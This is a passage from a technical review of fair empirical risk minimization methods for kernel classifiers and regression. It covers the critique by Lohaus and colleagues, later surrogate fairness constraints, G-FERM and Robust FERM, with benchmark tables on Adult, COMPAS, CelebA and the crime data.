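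The fourth reviewer found the theory mostly standard but thought the method had practical merit and could become a useful baseline. However, all the competing methods in the linear comparison used the same kind of model. The reviewer suspected that tackling the non-convex problem directly with a more expressive model, such as a decision forest, might produce a classifier that was both fairer and more accurate. The reviewer posted no response to the rebuttal.

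### Too relaxed to be fair

Lohaus and colleagues argue that a classifier can satisfy the linear constraint perfectly and still be very unfair. One reason is that the constraint does not depend on the intercept, a constant that a classifier may add to every score. In the earlier example, where four applicants score 1 and the other four score 7, −1, −1 and −1, the DEO is 0.75. If the classifier adds 2 to every score, it approves everyone and the DEO drops to 0. The two groups have equal average scores before and after the change, so both classifiers satisfy the constraint.

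Proposition 1 does not solve this problem. Lohaus and colleagues note that Donini and colleagues check Δ̂ only after training, which is too late to help. Requiring a small Δ̂ during training would make the optimization problem non-convex again. A guarantee before training would require a set of models that all have a small Δ̂, and it is unclear whether such a set exists.

The constraint is especially weak for flexible models. A model that can fit its boundary to individuals can equalize the averages by changing a few people's scores a lot, like the 7 in the example, while leaving almost every decision the same. Lohaus and colleagues trained RBF classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, using many combinations of fairness tolerance and complexity penalty. Tightening the tolerance had no effect on the gap in approval rates when the penalty was weak, and narrowed it only when a stronger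 penalty kept the model simple.

Their main experiment covers six datasets, with ten repetitions each and both linear and RBF kernels. Three are Adult, COMPAS and German. The others are CelebA (predicting from a photo's other attributes whether a celebrity is smiling), Dutch (predicting high or low income from census data) and Communities and Crime (predicting whether a community has above-average violent crime). They set the tolerance to zero, left the sensitive attribute out of x, and chose the remaining settings for accuracy alone. The table again gives accuracy followed by DEO, and omits Dutch and German because the unconstrained classifiers already had a DEO of 0.06 or less on them.

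| Dataset and kernel | No constraint | Donini and colleagues' constraint | SearchFair | Accuracy of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.84 / 0.26 | 0.84 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.01 | 0.52 |
| CelebA, RBF | 0.85 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Adult, linear | 0.81 / 0.18 | 0.81 / 0.11 | 0.76 / 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Adult, RBF | 0.82 / 0.24 | 0.81 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.05 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS, linear | 0.66 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.54 |
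| COMPAS, RBF | 0.67 / 0.23 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.62 / 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Communities, linear | 0.85 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.18 | 0.78 / 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Communities, RBF | 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.39 | 0.81 / 0.30 | 0.66 |

The result on CelebA with a linear kernel is the clearest evidence against the relaxation. On the test data, the constraint cut the difference in average scores from 0.52 to 0.03, but the DEO, the difference in true positive rates, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. SearchFair, Lohaus and colleagues' alternative, left the average scores 0.38 apart but reduced the DEO to 0.01.

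The RBF results on COMPAS are probably due to overfitting instead, since the constraint had made the average scores equal in training but they differed by 0.39 on the test data. With a linear kernel, the constraint produced a DEO of 0.01 on COMPAS, but the model was only as accurate as a constant prediction. SearchFair sometimes has the same weakness. On Adult with a linear kernel, it gets a perfect fairness score but is only as accurate as a constant prediction.

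SearchFair adds a convex stand-in for the gap between the groups to the training objective, with a weight λ. When λ is zero, the classifier favours one group, and when λ is large enough, it favours the other. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero at some value in between. The algorithm finds that value by binary search. At each step it trains a classifier with λ at the midpoint of the current range, measures which group is favoured, and keeps the half of the range in which the gap changes sign. The stand-in can be crude because the search uses the actual gap at every step.

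SearchFair trains a dozen or so classifiers instead of one, and its guarantee covers fairness but not accuracy. In practice the search also measures the gap on a sample, so the gap may still be large for new people, as the DEO of 0.30 on Communities shows. A method by Cotter and colleagues that works directly on the non-convex constraint did about as well as SearchFair. The fourth reviewer had asked for a comparison with this kind of method.

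In their experiment, Lohaus and colleagues changed the method Donini and colleagues published. They put the constraint into a different classifier, which scores people by their similarity to as many as 1,000 training examples, and they did not use the NVP. When they repeated the experiment with the NVP, the constrained classifiers became much fairer and on most datasets were as fair as SearchFair. With a linear kernel, the constraint still failed on CelebA and, for equal opportunity, on Adult.

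Lohaus and colleagues object that when the NVP is used, one cannot tell whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness. The 2018 results partly separate the two effects. On Adult, the NVP alone lowered the plain SVM's DEO from 0.18 to 0.14, and adding the constraint lowered it to 0.01. The NVP and the constraint seem to work best together, because the NVP can reject settings under which a flexible model satisfies the constraint without becoming fair. A lender who adopts the constraint should therefore also measure true positive rates on held-out data and use them to choose the model.

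### Later tests of linear constraints

Most later comparisons concern demographic parity rather than equal opportunity, but they are still relevant because the linear constraint has the same form in both cases. Many of them test the equivalent covariance constraint from Zafar and colleagues.

In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020), Padh, Antognini and colleagues replaced the straight line with a hyperbolic tangent, a curve that levels off for high scores. They report a better balance of accuracy and fairness than the linear covariance constraint achieved in most of eight comparisons. But they trained a neural network with two hidden layers and took the results for the linear constraint from Lohaus and colleagues, who had used a different classifier, so the curve may account for only part of the improvement.

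*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* makes a cleaner comparison, using the same linear classifier throughout on Adult, COMPAS and a bank's marketing data. An adjustable S-shaped curve with values between 0 and 1 produced smaller gaps in approval rates than the linear function, with less variation between runs and comparable accuracy. The linear function improved when the researchers rescaled one group's scores during training to bring the linear measure closer to the real gap, so some of its weakness can be fixed.

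*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) reports the most direct recent test. It uses a bound for curves that stay between 0 and 1. If every person's value on the curve is within γ of 0 or 1, and the groups' averages differ by at most ε, then the approval rates differ by at most ε + γ. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, for example, the gap is at most 0.06. No such bound is available for the linear function, because its values have no limits.

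Khatti and colleagues trained classifiers on the Adult dataset and a dataset of law students, requiring one group's approval rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's. A constraint using an ordinary S-shaped curve missed the target by a wide margin, but one using a curve 50 times steeper met it almost exactly, so the curve has to be steep as well as bounded. Tightening the covariance constraint also made approval rates more equal without much loss of accuracy, but it was hard to know in advance which limit would give the desired ratio. On this evidence, a linear constraint can reduce unfairness but is a poor way to meet a specific target.

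Steeper curves make the problem non-convex, so researchers still use convex substitutes when they need a problem they can solve reliably. For example, *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) uses two nonlinear convex approximations of a fairness constraint on COMPAS to test how fast an optimization algorithm converges.

Within fairness research, linear constraints have become less common as a benchmark. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) cites the 2018 paper as an example of methods that build fairness into training and so require retraining whenever the desired balance between fairness and accuracy changes. Retraining is quick for an SVM on a few thousand records but can be impractical for a large neural network. Sakata and Fukuchi compare their method with four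 other recent ones on Adult, COMPAS and two sets of face images, and none of the four uses a linear constraint.

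## How was the method extended to regression, and what has been built on it since?

The 2018 method sorts people into two classes and compares a handful of groups. It does not cover numerical outcomes or numerical sensitive attributes, and a university that wants to predict students' grades while treating poorer and richer students alike has both, in grades and incomes. Oneto, Donini and Pontil extended FERM to both cases in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization* and called the result G-FERM. They circulated a preprint in January 2019 and presented the final version at IJCNN, a conference on neural networks, in July 2020.

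### Cutting outcomes and groups into bins

G-FERM divides the range of outcomes into K bins and the range of the sensitive attribute into Q bins. For example, with ten bins for grades (the outcome) and five for income (the sensitive attribute), each student falls into one of 50 cells. The user chooses the bins, and the method treats everyone in a cell as alike.

Write L(k, q) for a model's expected loss on people whose true outcome is in bin k and whose sensitive attribute is in bin q. The loss may differ from one outcome bin to another. Definition 2 calls the model ε-loss general fair if

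(1/KQ²) Σ |L(k, p) − L(k, q)| ≤ ε, summing over every k, p and q

Groups are thus compared only among people with similar true outcomes, much as equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay.

Equalized odds is the special case with two labels and two groups (K = Q = 2), a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and ε = 0. The loss in the negative bin is then the false positive rate, and the loss in the positive bin is one minus the true positive rate, so both rates must match across the groups. For other values of ε the scale changes, because the average counts each pair of groups twice and also compares each group with itself. If true positive rates differ by 0.10 and false positive rates by 0.06, the definition gives (0.10 + 0.06)/4 = 0.04. A user who wants only equal opportunity can set the loss in the negative bin to zero.

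Oneto and colleagues also recover mean distance, an older measure for regression that compares the two groups' average predictions, by putting everyone in a single outcome bin. They do not state the loss, but it has to be the prediction itself, because their usual linear loss for regression, the prediction minus the true value, would equalize average errors instead. This matters when the groups' average outcomes differ. In one of their datasets, the two groups' average crime rates are 0.35 and 0.13, so if a model's average errors were equal, its average predictions for the groups would still be 0.22 apart.

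The measure they report in their experiments comes from Definition 1, in which the loss is 1 when the prediction falls outside the bin that contains the true outcome. They say that if a model meets this definition, its predictions are distributed independently of the sensitive attribute, but the definition doesn't guarantee that. A model would count as perfectly fair under Definition 1 if half its predictions for each sex landed in the correct bin, even if the rest were all too low for women and all too high for men.

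### The constraint for kernel models

As in 2018, the fairness condition is too irregular to optimize directly, so Oneto and colleagues replace its loss with the linear one. For a model f = ⟨w, φ⟩, let u(k, q) be the average feature vector of the training examples in a cell. The average prediction in that cell is ⟨w, u(k, q)⟩, and the constraint becomes

Σ |⟨w, u(k, p) − u(k, q)⟩| ≤ ε̂

Now put all the differences u(k, p) − u(k, q) side by side as the columns of a matrix A. The entries of Aᵀw are the gaps in average predictions, and the ℓ₁ norm of a vector is the sum of its entries' absolute values, so the same constraint reads

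‖Aᵀw‖₁ ≤ ε̂

This is convex, and a standard solver can minimize squared error plus λ‖w‖² under it.

The derivation omits the difference between two cells' average true outcomes, which should be part of the gap between them under the chosen loss. In classification that difference is zero, since everyone in a bin has the same label. In regression it can be as large as the width of the bin, so the constraint equalizes average predictions, not average errors. Equalizing one approximately equalizes the other only when the bins are narrow.

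When ε̂ = 0, the constraint amounts to K(Q − 1) separate equations for K outcome bins and Q groups. Ten bins give 10 equations with two groups and 40 with five. A linear model with 35 features can satisfy 40 independent equations only with w = 0, which gives everybody the same prediction.

### Experiments on crime rates and student grades

Oneto and colleagues used two datasets. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and the task is to predict the crime rate. The sensitive attribute is the share of the population that is Black, either split into high and low or divided into five equal intervals. The other dataset has 35 attributes and covers 5,000 students who enrolled at the University of Genoa in 2017–18. The task is to predict a student's average grade after the first semester. The sensitive attribute is sex in one experiment and income in another, with income divided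 into the university's five official tuition bands.

They measured accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and unfairness by the difference of general fairness (DGF), the left-hand side of Definition 1. The table gives MAPE followed by DGF for kernel regression without the sensitive attribute in x. They chose the settings of all these models with the NVP, adapted to regression.

| Groups and outcome bins | Crime, unconstrained | Crime, ε̂ = 0 | Students, unconstrained | Students, ε̂ = 0 |
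|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, K = 10 | 8.9 / 0.17 | 9.0 / 0.11 | 13.7 / 0.12 | 14.1 / 0.06 |
| 2 groups, K = 20 | not reported | 14.8 / 0.04 | not reported | 22.4 / 0.03 |
| 5 groups, K = 10 | 8.9 / 0.17 | 10.5 / 0.05 | 15.9 / 0.16 | 17.8 / 0.04 |

With two groups and ten bins, the constraint lowers DGF by a third on the crime data and by half on the student data, with almost no increase in error. The error increases more with five groups, which is consistent with the constraint growing from 10 equations to 40.

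With 20 outcome bins, the error rises by more than half on both datasets. DGF falls, but part of the fall may come from the measure itself. A narrower bin is harder to hit, so hit rates drop in both groups and the gap between them tends to shrink. A constant prediction always lands in the same bin and has a DGF of zero, so a model can also look fairer as its predictions get worse.

On the student data, tuning with the NVP reduced DGF about as much as adding the constraint did. A kernel model tuned only for accuracy had an error of 12.2 and a DGF of 0.19. Tuning it with the NVP lowered DGF to 0.12, and adding the constraint lowered it further to 0.06. On the crime data, the NVP alone barely changed DGF.

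The "continuous" sensitive attribute is divided into five groups. Communities that are 19 and 21 percent Black fall into different groups, while those at 21 and 39 percent fall into the same one. Donini and colleagues could already handle several groups, so the main novelty is the treatment of numerical outcomes.

Oneto and colleagues compared their method only with unconstrained versions of their own model, although they cite several earlier methods for fair regression, including a convex one by Berk and colleagues. The student data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat that half of the experiment.

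### Sums, averages and small cells

Definitions 1 and 2 divide by KQ², but the optimization problem and the formula for DGF omit the division, which changes the scale by a factor of 250 when K = 10 and Q = 5. The reported values of DGF must be averages. If the 0.04 for students in five income groups were a sum over 200 comparisons of different groups, the average gap would be 0.0002. That is much smaller than the change of about 0.01 in a hit rate when a single prediction changes in a typical cell of about 100 students.

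If DGF is read as an average over two groups, it is half the typical gap in hit rates. On that reading, the constraint narrowed the gap from about 34 to 22 percentage points on the crime data and from about 24 to 12 on the student data, so a good deal of unfairness remained.

The tolerance ε̂ also seems to apply to an average. When it was raised from 0 to 0.01, the error and DGF were exactly the same as with no constraint, for both datasets, both kinds of kernel, and with or without the sensitive attribute in x. If ε̂ applied to a sum, a value of 0.01 would limit the gap between the groups' average predicted crime rates to about 0.0005 in a typical bin, and it is hard to see how such a tight limit could have no effect. If it applies to an average, the allowed gap is about 0.02.

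The consistency theorem follows the one for FERM, with the two groups replaced by all the cells. Oneto and colleagues remark that its bound shrinks like √(1/n), where n is the size of the whole training set, and that this rate is optimal. This is true for the risk, but the fairness bound depends on the number of examples in each cell, and shrinks like √(KQ/n) if the cells are equal in size. For fixed K and Q this is still proportional to √(1/n), but the constant can be large.

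The student data show how large the slack can be. If all 5,000 students are training examples, K = 10 and Q = 5 leave about 100 in each cell. With B = 1/√n, as in the earlier illustration of Theorem 1, each cell contributes an uncertainty of 0.1, so each comparison of two groups adds 2 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.4 to the guaranteed gap. Averaged as in the definition, the slack is a little under 0.4. With five groups and a loss between 0 and 1, even the most unfair model has an average gap of at most 0.48. The crime data have about 40 communities per cell, which gives a slack of about 0.57, too large for the guarantee to rule anything out. Uneven cells would increase the slack in both cases.

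Proposition 1 also has a problem in the new version. In the 2018 version, Δ̂ was computed from the scores, and a short proof showed that it limited the DEO. In the new version, Oneto and colleagues assume that DGF exceeds the linear measure of unfairness by at most a small Δ̂, and conclude that the linear measure approximates DGF well. This conclusion is the assumption with one term moved across the inequality. The two quantities also have different units, since DGF compares probabilities and the linear measure compares grades or crime rates. Marking students out of 100 instead of out of 30 would change the linear measure but not DGF.

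When ε̂ = 0, the linear measure is zero on the training data, so the smallest possible Δ̂ is the training DGF. For the linear model of student grades without the sensitive attribute, the reported Δ̂ is 0.02, but DGF on the test data is 0.15. Most of that model's remaining unfairness therefore appears only on new students, as one would expect with small cells.

### A new relaxation for classification

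Later work from Genoa returned to classification and to the linear loss, the weakest part of the original method. In *Fair Empirical Risk Minimization Revised*, Franco, Oneto and Anguita (2023) proposed a broader definition of fairness and a new convex relaxation. They report stronger consistency properties than FERM's and better results on several real datasets.

Buselli's doctoral thesis under Oneto, *No Metric Is an Island* (2025), sets out the definition and what appears to be the same relaxation. The broader definition scores each prediction against a fixed target, such as approval, instead of the person's true label. It gives demographic parity, which the 2018 definition did not cover, when applied to everyone, and equal opportunity again when applied only to people whose true label is positive.

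The relaxation replaces the single straight line with two curves. For a creditworthy applicant with score t, the hinge loss max{0, 1 − t} is never below the hard loss, and min{1, −t} is never above it. (Buselli first prints the lower curve as min{1, 1 − t}, which is wrong, since at t = 0.5 it equals 0.5 while the hard loss is 0. Her later formulas use the correct curve.) If group a has the higher rejection rate, the gap between the groups is at most

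average of max{0, 1 − t} in group a − average of min{1, −t} in group b

The first curve is convex and the second is concave, so their difference is convex and a solver can handle it. A second inequality with the groups swapped covers the opposite case. Buselli solves the problem with one inequality at a time, then checks which group the model disadvantages.

The new bound handles extreme scores better than the old one. In the earlier example, with scores of 7, −1, −1 and −1 in one group and four scores of 1 in the other, the linear constraint measures no gap, although the true gap is 0.75. The hinge loss is the same for a score of 7 as for a score of 1, and the new bound comes to 1.5 + 1 = 2.5.

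That number is hard to interpret on its own, however, because the bound is never small for a fair model. The two curves are at least 1 apart at every score, so if both groups have identical scores, the bound is at least 1 even though the true gap is 0. A tolerance near zero would therefore exclude a model that treats the groups exactly alike. When all scores lie between −1 and 1, the bound equals the old linear measure, the difference in average scores, plus 1. The relaxation can therefore improve on the old constraint only with a tolerance of around 1, which guarantees nothing about the true gap.

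### Unequal vulnerability to altered inputs

Two groups can have the same approval rate and still differ in how easily a small change to the input overturns a decision, a disparity researchers call robustness bias. Suppose every creditworthy applicant in group a scores 2 and every one in group b scores 0.2. The lender approves them all, so the DEO is 0. If an adversary can alter an application enough to lower its score by 0.5, all the applicants in group b lose the loan, while those in group a keep it.

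In *Mitigating Robustness Bias* (2023), Franco, Oneto and Anguita adapted FERM to the problem, and Buselli developed the idea into robust fair empirical risk minimization, or Robust FERM. Both replace the ordinary loss with the worst loss an adversary can cause by moving the input a distance of at most ρ. The learning problem then has the same form as before:

minimize the worst-case risk, subject to a gap of at most ε between the groups' worst-case losses

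In the example, the worst-case gap is 1. Buselli proves that the solution on a sample approaches the best model in the set in both worst-case risk and worst-case gap. The proof splits the excess risk into the same three pieces as the proof of Theorem 1, and the guarantee again depends on the size of the smaller group.

For a linear model, the worst alteration lowers every creditworthy applicant's score by ρ‖w‖. Under the linear loss, this raises each of their losses by the same amount, so the difference between the groups stays the same and the constraint for altered inputs is identical to the ordinary one. Buselli, whose thesis was supervised by one of the method's inventors, takes this as further evidence that the linear loss is "not theoretically grounded". That is a little harsh in this case, because the ordinary constraint with ε = 0 would already have ruled out the model in the example,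 where the groups' average scores differ by 1.8. In a linear model, equal average scores mean that the two groups are on average equally far from the threshold, although individuals within them may not be.

Buselli uses the two-curve relaxation instead and describes versions for linear models, kernel models and neural networks. For a linear model, she solves a series of convex problems, each with a fixed value for the length of w. For kernel models and neural networks, the training program has to search for harmful alterations, add them to the data and retrain. She reports no experiments with Robust FERM.

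Franco and colleagues ran a small experiment with linear models on the Arrhythmia dataset, using demographic parity as the fairness criterion. They found the best balance between worst-case error and the worst-case gap when they used both the protection against altered inputs and the fairness constraint. But their plots cover tolerances from 0 to 0.2, and the two inequalities they print can't both hold at a tolerance below 1, because the left-hand sides always add up to at least 2. The program they ran must have differed from the formula, so the experiment provides little evidence about the method as published. They called the work a first step that needs stronger evidence.

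### Fairness when a model is updated

Buselli's thesis also contains a more fully tested application of the framework. When a lender retrains a model on more data, overall accuracy usually rises, but the new model gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. If these new mistakes fall more heavily on one group, Buselli calls this "unfair regression", where "regression" means getting worse, not predicting a number. Her remedy is ERM with a limit on the difference between the groups, plus a tuning rule much like the NVP, which accepts up to 10 percent more error than the best setting in exchange for less unfairness.

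An equality constraint on the hinge loss would not be convex, so she limited the new mistakes in only one group and chose the group by tuning. She tested this on German, Arrhythmia, COMPAS and Adult, repeating each experiment 30 times. The difference between the groups fell in every setting, but sometimes the updated model was much less accurate than it would have been without the remedies. On COMPAS with a linear SVM, an ordinary update raised accuracy from 57 to 74 percent and produced a difference of 0.13. With both remedies the difference fell to 0.05, but accuracy rose only to 64 percent, less than half the gain from the ordinary update.

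### Use by other researchers

Oneto co-wrote or supervised all of these extensions, and none of them includes an independent test of G-FERM or Robust FERM. Other researchers have mainly cited the 2018 paper as an example of one kind of fairness method. Lohaus and colleagues class it among "direct methods", which learn a fair and accurate classifier in a single step rather than adjusting one after training. They also tested its constraint, so their paper is more useful as evidence than most of the later citations.

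The most recent papers cite the method more often than they compare against it in experiments. Sakata and Fukuchi cite it without testing it, and Khatti and colleagues tested only the related covariance constraint. Amazon's example notebook, by contrast, teaches the method to practitioners.
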